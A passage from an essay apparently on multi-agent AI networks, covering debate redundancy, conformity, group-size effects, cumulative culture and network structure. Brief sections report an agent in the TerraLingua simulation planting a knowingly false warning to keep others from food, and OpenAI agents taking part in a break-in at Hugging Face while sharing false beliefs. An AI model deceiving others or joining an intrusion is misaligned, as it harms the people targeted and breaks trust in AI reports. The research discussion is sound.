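The groups may be less redundant than these numbers suggest. Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly measure the variety of answers, so agents that agree because they are all right also count as redundant. One model was right 87% of the time alone, and five debating copies of it counted as 1.02 agents. A ceiling was also inevitable on the multiple-choice questions, because four options allow at most four different answers, however many agents there are. The mathematics problems had no such limit, which makes them the better test. A separate measure of whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions also showed a ceiling on all three sets.

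Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral models in equal numbers raised the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.8 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA. β stayed near zero, so the mixed groups still had a ceiling, although the paper's abstract describes the result as an escape from the hard ceiling. The formula for the effective number would predict a higher but still limited ceiling if models from different developers still share many of their mistakes.

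### How discussion removes differences

Exchanging answers can make agents more alike without making the group more accurate. On the mathematics problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with two controls. In one, each agent reread only its own earlier answer. In the other, it read other agents' answers to unrelated questions. Thirty agents in either control counted as about six effective agents, but thirty debating agents counted as only 1.8. Accuracy rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28% whether agents debated or reread their own answers. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from attempting the problem a second time, not from reading other agents' answers.

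Their model of this process assumes that each agent in the minority has a fixed chance α of adopting the most common answer each time it reads an agent that gives it. If every agent reads k others in each of τ rounds, the remaining disagreement shrinks by a factor of about

(1 − α)^(kτ).

Disagreement should fall about as much when each agent reads two others per round for six rounds as when it reads four per round for three rounds. On the mathematics problems, the two arrangements produced levels of agreement within 0.04 of each other. A developer who wants to preserve differences between agents can therefore limit either the number of rounds or the number of agents each one reads per round.

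Discussion sometimes moves a group towards the truth. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran over 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents exchanging messages for eight rounds. In the main experiments, each community used one of four small models. Some communities answered two-option mathematics questions, and each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem. Others agreed or disagreed with political statements, and each agent had the profile of a different person.

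The agents usually began with weak opinions. As they talked, their opinions grew stronger and more communities reached consensus. With all four models, majorities on the mathematics questions changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. El and colleagues fitted a model of social influence to the data and found that agents with the correct answer had more influence on their neighbours. Some of the improvement may still have come from repeated attempts, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's controls.

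On the political statements, majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left. No correct answer could explain the shift, so a likely cause is a tendency in the models themselves. Consensus is weak evidence of accuracy, because a shared bias can produce it as easily as a good argument can.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model when a correct minority can win over a group. When an agent's answer differs from the majority it sees, it gives the majority's answer anyway with probability c. It then also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it voices its own answer instead, disagreement can prompt it and others to reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves agents towards the correct answer. In each round, a small correct minority changes in size by a factor of

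1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows if c, the fraction of the time that agents withhold dissent, is below a critical value, c* = γ/(γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, c* is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 27% a round when agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, but shrinks by 17% a round when they withhold it 70% of the time. If reconsidering leads agents away from the truth as often as towards it, γ is zero and speaking up doesn't help.

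Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on a task in which each agent may have only some of the clues and the group must share them to find the answer. This resembles a network with dispersed data more than an ordinary exam question does. They measured "private" answers with a separate query that no other agent could see. As the model predicts, the further a group's withholding rate was above the critical value, the less the group gained from discussion. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

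Models that reason at length before answering hid disagreement less often, but they also switched to the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only clues that supported their own view. Switching off their reasoning increased the gain from discussion. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents to repeat the majority's answer removed nearly all the gain. Forcing them to state their own answer helped only one model, probably because the others' public and private answers already matched. So asking agents to be honest is not enough if they give up their own answers too easily.

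### When group size changes the outcome

Interaction can also create preferences that the individual agents don't have. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies agents playing a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger population.

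Populations usually settled on one word, but often not as the agents' first choices would suggest. Some populations amplified a slight preference. Others reliably favoured one word even though individual agents had been neutral. A few settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

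Population size matters because luck has more influence in small populations, where a word that happens to get ahead early can spread to every agent. In large populations, early luck averages out, and how agents respond to their recent encounters determines the result. For every combination of model and words that reached consensus, a large enough population chose the same word every time. The size needed ranged from two agents to about 10,000. NERDS (2026), a research group involved in the study, points out that two populations of the same model doing the same task can reach opposite outcomes simply because one is larger.

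The game rewards agreement and has no right answer, so it doesn't show that large groups reason badly. Every population used a single model, and Flint and colleagues simulated the large ones from that model's word probabilities, a method they had checked against live runs. But the study shows another way a network can be hard to bound, because a test of one agent, or even of twenty, may not predict what a thousand will settle on.

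### Overlap between specialists

Narrow agents trained on different data should share fewer mistakes than copies of one model in different roles. But they can correct one another only where their abilities overlap. If only one agent in a hospital's network can read scans, no other agent can check its readings, however different the agents are. In the earlier example with 100 skills, having two differently trained agents for every skill would make each skill more reliable, but it would double the number of agents without adding any new skills.

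Agents also need some independence before they exchange views. The simplest way to provide it is to have each agent record its answer before reading anyone else's, so that the original answers remain available for comparison even if discussion later produces a consensus. Keeping groups partly separate can also preserve differences for longer. In the simulations in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), placing agents with similar knowledge near one another preserved more variety across the whole network.

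A network can therefore rely on its agents to correct one another only if several of them can judge the same work, they differ in base model, data or tools, and they form their own answers before seeing the others'. Giving copies of one model different personas is a poor substitute for such differences. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it raised the best accuracy by less than one percentage point.

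## How knowledge builds up across a population

Agents can improve a single piece of work by catching one another's mistakes. A network can also improve from one task to the next if its members keep what others have learned and add to it. Researchers call this cumulative culture when it produces knowledge or techniques that no single member could have invented alone. It could help a network adapt to new kinds of tasks as well as cover familiar ones, because agents that lack a specialist for a new kind of task might develop one in small steps.

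The learners need not be very intelligent. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with homing pigeons. Two birds flew home together many times. The researchers then replaced one with a bird that didn't know the route, let the new pair make more flights, and then replaced the more experienced bird. They repeated this several times. Each newcomer learned a route from its partner, and the pairs kept making it more direct, although no bird took part in the whole series.

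### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna think human ability has a similar origin. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) compares a society to a brain whose neurons are people. They argue that people copy others who seem successful, often without understanding why a technique works, and that inventions emerge from this copying much as thoughts emerge from the firing of neurons. New ideas come from luck, combinations of existing ideas and small improvements. How fast they come depends on how many people learn from one another, how much their ideas vary, and how accurately skills and knowledge pass from one learner to the next (transmission fidelity). As evidence that individual intelligence isn't enough, they point to explorers who failed to survive in unfamiliar places because they lacked the necessary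 know-how.

*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that populations also make their individual members more capable. A person who has learned inventions such as counting systems and fractions can solve problems that an equally gifted person who hasn't learned them can't. The paper also cites an analysis by Winkler and colleagues of US patents from 1880 to 1940, which used the variety of surnames in a county as a rough measure of how varied its people's backgrounds were. People with the same surname produced more patents if they lived in a more varied county. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so Winkler and colleagues also used chance influences on where immigrants settled, such as where railway companies had laid tracks, to try to isolate the effect of variety.

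If this account is right, much of what makes a person generally capable came from a population. But the people in that population were general learners. The same child could learn to weave nets, navigate by the stars or do algebra. Muthukrishna and Henrich's simulations also suggest that cumulative culture is more likely to begin in species whose members already learn well on their own. The theory therefore explains how general learners with limited knowledge can know far more together than any of them could discover alone, but it doesn't establish that narrow agents, each able to learn only one kind of thing, could do the same.

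An experiment with sticklebacks comes a little closer to a network of specialists. According to Whiten and colleagues, researchers trained some fish to find their way to a feeding place and others to enter the feeder through a small hole. Shoals with both kinds got more members into the feeder, and got them in faster, than shoals with only one kind or neither. The other fish probably learned the whole task in the process, but the researchers didn't track them afterwards.

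### How copying can improve or erode a skill

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) worked out when copying raises a population's skill and when it lowers it. Suppose N people in each generation learn to make fishing nets by trying to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than this expert because they misunderstand or forget something. A few do better, through luck or experiment. Henrich represents the outcomes with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The most common outcome is α below the expert's skill, and β measures how widely the outcomes spread.

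The average of a Gumbel distribution is 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the expert. The expert, as the best of N people, was on average β ln N above the rest of their own generation. From one generation to the next, average skill therefore changes by

β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The loss in copying pulls skill down. The second term pushes it up, because a larger or more varied population is more likely to include someone exceptional for the next generation to copy. The two balance when the number of learners is

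N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

Skill grows in a population larger than N* and decays in a smaller one. The table gives this threshold for skills that are increasingly hard to copy, and the change in average skill per generation for two population sizes.

| α/β | Learners needed to stop decay | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9β | +2.3β |
| 6 | 227 | +2.9β | +1.3β |
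| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.3β |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.7β |

Raising α/β by one multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. A population that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800 would lose the hardest skill in the table but keep improving at the other three.

Small gains in transmission fidelity greatly lower the population threshold. If α/β is 8, reducing α by a tenth lowers the threshold from about 1,670 learners to about 750. Adding people helps much less, because the change per generation depends only on the logarithm of N. Doubling a population adds 0.69β to that change, whether the population has a hundred members or a million.

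Variation is just as necessary. If β were zero, every learner would end up exactly α below the expert, and skill would decay in a population of any size. If α were zero too, everyone would match the expert and nobody would do better. All improvement therefore comes from the same mistakes and experiments that make copying unreliable.

The formula also assumes that learners can tell who is best. If they chose their teachers at random, the ln N term would disappear and skill would change by −α + 0.577β per generation. With an α/β of 5, skill would fall by 4.4β per generation, whatever the population size.

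In the model, a population above the threshold improves at a constant rate forever, but no real craft improves this way. The formula is therefore better for comparing skills or populations than for forecasting progress.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At a site called Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, meanwhile, improved slightly.

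The model predicts this if isolation reduced the number of learners and bone tools were harder to make than stone ones. Henrich estimates the number of learners (N) at about 800, out of an estimated population of 4,000 at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and older people, and counts only one sex because men and women did different work.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth making in their climate. In response, Henrich points to Tierra del Fuego, which is further south and has similar winds, vegetation and food. People there made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that used seven different tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. This makes a purely climatic explanation less likely, though it is only one comparison.

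Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, question whether the Tasmanians lost much technology. Bone points are the only artefact they are known to have stopped making, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder to make. If they had stopped making bone points because there were too few skilled people to copy, they should have lost these harder skills first.

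Henrich's list of missing technology is much longer, but it combines things the Tasmanians lost with things they may never have had, such as boomerangs and fishing nets. A small, isolated population might well invent less. That would fit the general idea, but it would not show that a skill decayed because people copied it badly, which is what the model was meant to explain.

### Toolkits elsewhere

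The best-known support from other places comes from *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), by the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd. They compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact, counting the kinds of tools and the number of working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored one, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

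Ten groups is a small sample, but *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) reports similar results for 40 small-scale societies that produce their own food. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. It remained a significant predictor when the analysis included the risk of food running out.

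Other tests have gone against the theory. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, and only two supported a role for population. In four of the others, tool complexity was related only to environmental risk. Vaesen and colleagues add that the two favourable studies did not control for specialisation. A large society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who may make more complicated things because they get more practice, not because they have more people to copy.

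Vaesen and colleagues also reject the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only their parents, or only the most common behaviour, population size had no effect on skill.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied later in 2016. They argue that people learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is clearly more successful, as when Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters. Henrich's original paper had already covered a mixture of this kind. If people copy the best performer a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, average skill changes by

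p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

Improvement is slower, but the threshold is the same. This version assumes that copying a parent causes no loss on average. If it causes a loss, the true threshold is higher.

Their other main reply is that N means the number of people who share knowledge, not the number a census would count. A band of 50 people who often meet their neighbours may belong to a learning population of thousands. This is a reasonable defence, since Henrich defined N that way from the start. But it makes the theory hard to test on past societies, because researchers rarely know how much contact people had, and they can always blame a failed prediction on contact that nobody measured. (Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on it.)

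Population size may also matter for a simpler reason. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023), which calls the hypothesis "prominent yet highly debated", notes that a larger group contains more potential inventors, and that a tool is less likely to disappear if more people know how to make it. Neither effect requires anyone to identify the best performer. The historical record seems to support this simpler explanation better than Henrich's mechanism.

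### Laboratory populations

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can control who learns from whom. The biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues published one of the best known in 2013. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, reports that they put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, showed them how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, and had them draw one 15 times in a computer game. According to an account on the website Madan, nets earned more but were harder to make. After each round, students could see how well the rest of their group had done and watch how one other member had made their design.

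Nature summarised the result and that of a similar study by Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues as showing that larger groups were better at maintaining and improving cultural knowledge. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the students' scores and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that whether to analyse groups or individuals depends on the question. For an agent network, the group is usually what matters, because if one agent in sixteen can still make a good net, the network can give it the job.

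Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers in chains of learners. According to Whiten and colleagues, learners in some chains could observe only one person from the previous generation, while learners in others could observe five. In one experiment, people with no experience learned to use image-editing software. Over ten generations, the chains with five teachers improved steadily and those with one did not improve. A second experiment began with people trained to tie complicated knots. The skill declined in both kinds of chain, but faster with one teacher. This decline resembles, on a laboratory scale, what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania.

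Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found the same kind of effect among 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reported the opposite in an experiment with paper planes. Flight distances improved over the generations when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four. Even with one predecessor, people improved only about as much as those who practised alone. People with more predecessors had access to better planes, but they may have had too many designs to keep in mind, making it harder to pick out what was worth copying.

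These experiments involve simple tasks and a few rounds of learning, so they provide little evidence about how a civilisation develops. They are still more useful than the toolkit studies for thinking about agents. They suggest that having more sources of knowledge helps learners who can compare them and may harm learners who can't.

### When agents can copy exactly

A developer can copy an agent's instructions, code or trained model without error, which makes α zero in Henrich's model. Unlike the Tasmanians' skills, an agent's skill then needs no minimum population to survive, because a single stored copy is enough.

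But exact copying also makes β zero. A thousand identical copies of the best agent preserve its skill but add little beyond the random variation in their answers.

Agents can get around this by keeping stored skills separate from experiments, which people find difficult. The network keeps the best version of a skill unchanged, lets agents try out altered copies, and replaces the stored version only if a copy does better. A failed experiment then wastes some time, but the skill is not lost. Progress depends on whether the comparison between versions is reliable. Even one agent could make progress this way, and a larger population would mainly make it faster. Qi and colleagues' Economy of Minds worked roughly like this, using a market to compare versions.

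A less favourable outcome is also possible, in which copying errors (α) shrink but so does variation (β). *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) explores this with Henrich's model. It models people who use AI, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. In one case, AI does most of the work for people, and both α and β fall by half. In the other, people take advice from AI but do the work themselves, so α falls by 20% and β by only 5%. The populations that left the work to AI were ahead at first, but those that only took advice overtook them after 18 generations.

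Henrich's formula helps explain why. Halving both α and β leaves the threshold unchanged but halves the rate of improvement. With an α/β of 5 and 1,000 learners, skill would rise by 2.5β per generation without AI, by 1.2β if AI did most of the work and by 3.1β if it only gave advice, where β is its value before AI. The sizes of the reductions in α and β are assumed, and different sizes could change the order of these results. The example shows that better copying can slow a population's improvement if it reduces variation too much.

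An agent can copy a file exactly without gaining the skill it describes. Advice to check the footnotes for restated revenue is useless to an agent that can't find footnotes. Agents that run the same model can probably use each other's notes fairly well, but agents with different models or tools may lose a good deal in the transfer, in which case α is no longer zero.

This problem is worse for narrow agents, because each can learn from only part of the network. Suppose 1,000 agents are divided equally among 100 specialities and can learn only from others in their own. N is then 10 for every skill. By Henrich's formula, ten learners can sustain a skill only if its α/β is below about 2.9, whereas 1,000 agents who could all learn from one another could sustain a skill with an α/β of up to about 7.5. Vaesen and colleagues make a related point about human societies, where specialisation leaves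 fewer people to learn each craft from, although practice may more than make up for it. Exact storage would keep a small speciality's knowledge from being lost, but its new ideas would still have to come from ten agents instead of a thousand, unless agents in other specialities could contribute useful ones.

### TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tested whether AI agents build on one another's work when they have little guidance. Each run began with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. They had to find food, could reproduce, and lived for at most 100 time steps. Each agent could carry forward only a short note to itself. It could also leave "artifacts", pieces of text that outlasted it and that other agents could read, edit, pass on or destroy. The researchers ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run.

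In the main version, the agents developed long lineages of artifacts. The longest lineage in a run averaged 175 artifacts. One lineage began with notes about first meetings and offers to collaborate. Later agents turned these into a protocol for sharing energy and then into a detailed plan, which also drew on other agents' maps of where food was.

In another version, agents could write artifacts but not read any afterwards. Lineages stayed shallow, and each agent produced 3.3 artifacts on average instead of 5.3. The artifacts were also simpler, scoring 0.60 instead of 0.68 on a measure of vocabulary, sentence structure and similar features.

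The difference in lineages is almost inevitable, since an agent can hardly build on a text it can't read. Another language model also constructed the lineages, by judging from the records which artifacts had influenced which. Runs of the main version lasted about 17 full lifespans on average, so many of the links in a lineage of 175 artifacts must be between artifacts written within the same lifetime, not between generations.

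It is also unclear whether the accumulated knowledge was useful. Populations that couldn't read artifacts survived longer, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671, perhaps because the agents had less to process. The complexity score measures how elaborate a text is, not whether it helps agents find food. Some artifacts were harmful by design. One agent left a warning that food was scarce in the south, but stated in its private reasoning that this was a lie to keep others away.

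The simulation illustrates the difference between novelty and accumulation. With plentiful food and a longer memory, about 1.1% of artifacts were highly novel, compared with 0.2% in the main version. But the agents built less on earlier ideas, and the longest lineages were shorter, averaging 102 artifacts.

Every agent in TerraLingua ran the same general 32-billion-parameter language model. The results therefore show that general agents with short lives and poor memories will use a shared store if they have one. An agent that could only look for food might have had no use for a protocol for sharing energy.

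### Shared knowledge that is false

The OpenAI agents that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also built up shared knowledge, although nobody had meant them to. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that the agents had shared findings and beliefs and built on each other's work. Conditions for copying and storing knowledge were almost ideal, because the agents' message board kept what each one wrote and the others did not have to rediscover it.

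But some of the shared beliefs were false. In Henrich's model, every learner can see who is most skilled, so better techniques spread and worse ones die out. On the message board, agents had no reliable way to tell true beliefs from false ones and could copy either just as easily. Later work based on a false belief may even have made that belief look better supported. These agents, too, ran general models, so they could read and act on almost anything another agent had written, which helped both discoveries and mistakes spread. Narrow agents might share fewer discoveries and fewer mistakes.

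### What a network needs

To build up knowledge, a network of narrow agents needs a shared store that outlasts its members and copying faithful enough for other agents to use what they find there. It also needs a steady supply of new variations and a way to tell which are better. Digital storage is cheap, and developers can add variation by using different models or encouraging agents to experiment.

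It is easy to tell better work from worse when results can be checked quickly, for example by running a program's tests. Coverage of such tasks could therefore improve steadily. New kinds of task often can't be checked this quickly. If a network files faulty returns for a new kind of tax, the tax authority may take a year to reject them, and the agents may keep copying the same mistake until then.

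## Which patterns of connection help discovery

The links between agents determine how quickly a discovery spreads and affect whether anyone makes the next one. Suppose 100 agents sit in a circle, and each sees the two nearest agents on each side and copies the best solution it can see. A good solution takes 25 rounds to reach the whole circle. If every agent can see every other, it takes one round. Faster spread helps if no better solution exists, but if one does, all 100 agents are now working on the same inferior solution. In the circle, many would have kept trying other things for up to 25 rounds, and one might have found something better.

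### Two studies that disagree

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman modelled this trade-off with a kind of problem borrowed from evolutionary biology, the NK landscape. A solution consists of N yes-or-no choices, and its value is the average of what they contribute:

V = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/N.

In the NK model, a solution consists of N choices, each of which contributes to the solution's score. Each contribution depends on the choice itself and on K of the others. If K is zero, an agent that improves one choice at a time will always reach the best solution. If K is larger, changing one choice also changes what several others contribute. An agent can then get stuck on a peak, a solution that no single change improves, even when a better one exists elsewhere. Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu (2016) re-created the model in *Collective search on rugged landscapes* and found an average of 1,143 peaks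 among about a million possible solutions when N is 20 and K is 5.

In each round, an agent copied its contacts' best solution if it was better than its own. Otherwise, the agent tried changing one choice and kept the change if it helped. Well-connected groups improved faster, but groups with few links eventually found better solutions.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reached the opposite conclusion in an experiment with people, published in 2012. Players searched a two-dimensional map with many peaks for the position that paid the most, and better-connected groups did better. In an earlier abstract that seems to describe the same experiment, Mason writes that each player could see where three others had searched and what they had earned, and could copy them exactly. If every player saw three others, the groups differed in how many steps separated the players, not in how many links they had.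 Mason also reports a social dilemma in which individuals earned more by copying, but the group did better when its members explored.

### Why the task matters

Barkoczi and colleagues tested whether differences in the tasks could explain the disagreement. They simulated 100 agents on 15 landscapes: two NK landscapes, Mason and Watts's landscape, and twelve that engineers use to test search methods. Each agent was connected either to all the others or to only four.

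The group with few links ended up with better solutions on the NK landscapes and on some of the maps, especially when agents could search only in small steps. On Mason and Watts's map, the fully connected group was ahead at first, but the group with few links caught up. The simulation therefore reproduces the early advantage of well-connected groups but not a lasting one.

The number of peaks cannot be the whole explanation. Mason and Watts's map had about 1,090 peaks, almost as many as the NK landscape with a K of 5, yet the two networks ranked in opposite orders on the map and the landscape.

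A better explanation is how easily an agent can escape from a peak. On all 13 maps, agents searching alone did better by trying random positions than by taking small steps, while on the NK landscapes small steps worked better. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) makes a similar argument about Mason and Watts's experiment. A player could move from any position on the map to any other, so one lucky guess could free a group stuck on a low peak, and good connections would then spread it. Technology rarely allows such jumps. For example, nobody could invent a jet engine without first having turbines and heat-resistant alloys.

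This still leaves some results unexplained. The group with few links also did better on two of the maps, where jumps were possible in principle. Barkoczi and colleagues leave open which features of a task favour which network. The networks differed little on the simplest tasks.

People can also do better with fewer links when the task rewards gradual search. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 data science competitions in which participants tried to improve a statistical model by changing one variable at a time or copying a neighbour's better solution. They gave the same problem to pairs of teams, one well connected and one poorly connected, and the poorly connected team found the better solution every time. This task is closer to useful work than finding a point on a map, though the rules still limited participants to small steps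 and copying.

### What agents do with their links

The best network also depends on how agents choose what to copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which poorly connected groups did better than well-connected ones when agents copied their most successful contact, but worse when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. This matters for language models because the debating agents described earlier often adopted the majority's answer.

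*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) also models agents working together on a solution that neither would have found alone. In its model, sparse networks work better when agents mostly copy, and dense ones work better when they mostly collaborate. When agents only copied, the group often did worse than the same agents working independently. In one test, the agents had ten rounds to collaborate and then copy. If they collaborated for at least one round before copying, the fully connected group's best and average solutions were both better than those of a group arranged in a chain. Dense links seem to do the most harm when agents use them to copy too early.

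Agents may also experiment less because they expect others to do it for them. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) models agents that plan ahead and can learn from their neighbours' successes as well as their own. In this model, the more links the network has, the less its members find out in total. They are best off at an intermediate density, where they still experiment enough and the results spread reasonably fast. A developer who owns all the agents can tell them to keep experimenting, but that would be harder in a market where each agent pays for its own experiments.

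### The potion task

None of these tasks captures how inventions build on one another. Derex and Boyd designed one that does, in which players mix a remedy for an imaginary virus. It works as follows:

1. Players start with six ingredients and combine three at a time. They can use the same ingredient more than once, and order doesn't matter, which gives 56 possible mixtures.
2. Every mixture earns a score, but two of the 56 also produce a new ingredient. One produces A1 and the other B1.
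3. Mixtures containing A1 score higher, and the best of them produces A2, which leads in the same way to A3. A separate path leads from B1 to B3.
4. To go further, a player must combine A3 with B3.

The scoring makes it costly to change paths. The six starting ingredients belong to two hidden types, each with values of 6, 8 and 10. The score of a mixture is

(1 + 0.5α)(S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/β,

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the ingredients' values. α is 0, 1 or 2 for one, two or three different ingredients, and β is 1 if they all belong to one type and 2 if they don't. The best starting mixture uses all three ingredients of one type and scores 2 × 24 = 48. Mixtures containing a new ingredient also earn a bonus of 90% of the best score at the level below. A player who has found A1 therefore gives up points by going back to the starting ingredients to look for B1.

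Derex and Boyd recruited 144 students and divided them into 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 turns. In 12 groups, each student saw the other five members' mixtures after every turn. The other 12 groups were partially connected. Each was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's mixtures. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three turns and then returned to their own pair for three, until every player had made one visit.

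| Result | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Found B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Found both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that found both A3 and B3 combined them. The fully connected groups scored higher early on, but they found their best solutions after only 35 turns on average and then stayed with them. Players usually adopted a new ingredient within two turns of its discovery, so one early success led all six to pursue the same approach.

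Partial connectivity doesn't guarantee that groups explore both paths. If each of g separate subgroups picks one of two paths at random, the chance that they cover both is

1 − 2^(1−g).

With three pairs, the chance that both paths are covered is 75%, so about three of the twelve groups should have all their pairs on one path, and three did. In two other groups, the pairs started on different paths, but those on the less rewarding path switched after a visit, and the group never found both ingredients.

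Copies of one language model may all prefer the same path, which makes their subgroups less likely to cover both. If each subgroup chooses path A 90% of the time, three subgroups cover both paths only 27% of the time, and ten cover both 65% of the time. Separation only preserves differences between groups, so those differences have to come from something else.

### Hunter-gatherers and other network shapes

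Migliano and colleagues (2020) mapped the partially connected social networks of hunter-gatherers, in which families belong to camps and friendships connect the camps. They then simulated a version of the potion task on these networks, and the simulated groups combined the two paths sooner than fully connected groups did. Camp membership also changed over time. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) compares such societies to ant colonies, where contacts are brief, rather than brains, where the links between neurons last.

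Knowledge in these societies can be spread across many people. The BaYaka, foragers in central Africa, use 32 medicinal plants, but no individual in one study knew all of them, according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*. The group therefore knew more than any one member, although this alone doesn't show that the arrangement of camps was the reason.

In *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021) tested whether hunter-gatherer networks are especially good for discovery or merely better than fully connected ones. They simulated the potion task on six kinds of network, with 64, 144 or 324 agents and 8 to 30 links per agent, and ran every combination 5,000 times. One kind had nested groups like those of hunter-gatherers, while others had random links, a grid or separate modules.

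Fully connected networks were slower than partially connected ones at every size. Cantor and colleagues put the difference from random networks at 65%, but their statistical model uses the logarithm of time, so this isn't a direct comparison of times. Among the partially connected networks, no structure was fastest in every condition. When a discovery reached all of an agent's contacts at once, the hunter-gatherer structure was the slowest of the six in seven of the eleven combinations of size and number of links. Chance also affected discovery times far more than structure did.

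The best number of links depended on population size. Sparse networks did best with 64 agents and denser ones with 324, perhaps because a large population is more likely to start on both paths before either spreads to everyone. In strongly divided networks, new products also spread more slowly and were more likely to die out, which time to first discovery doesn't measure. Dying out is less of a problem for agents with a reliable shared store.

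Partial connection also works better than isolation or full connection in other models, including the one in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018). But the best density of links depends on the goal. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025), adding links to a random network always raised the highest level of development but reduced the number of different innovations. The average agent's payoff peaked at an intermediate density. A developer who needs one excellent product might therefore want more links than one who needs a wide range of products.

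### Language models playing Little Alchemy

Researchers have repeated these experiments with artificial agents. In 2022, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues studied agents that learned by trial and error and shared their experience with each other. They found that links that changed over time helped with innovation tasks like the potion task.

*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) then tested language models on a larger game, Little Alchemy 2. Players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine two items at a time to make new ones, such as steam from water and fire. The game has 720 items. Each group had six copies of GPT-3.5, and each copy had 200 attempts. In some groups, all six agents saw one another's attempts. In others, they worked in pairs and occasionally visited another pair for 50 steps.

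The groups with changing links found more items, but only when the researchers made copying perfect by placing each agent's new items directly in its contacts' inventories. When agents had to read about a discovery and reproduce it themselves, the two arrangements did equally well. The agents were slow to use what others had found, especially in fully connected groups, where they had more to read, so dense links had little chance to make them converge too early.

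GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a single GPT-3.5 agent explored no better than one choosing combinations at random. Stronger models probably copy more reliably, which could make the arrangement of links matter more. But they may also reproduce solutions to the game from their training data, and Nisioti and colleagues did not rule this out even for GPT-3.5.

### Programs that decide what to share

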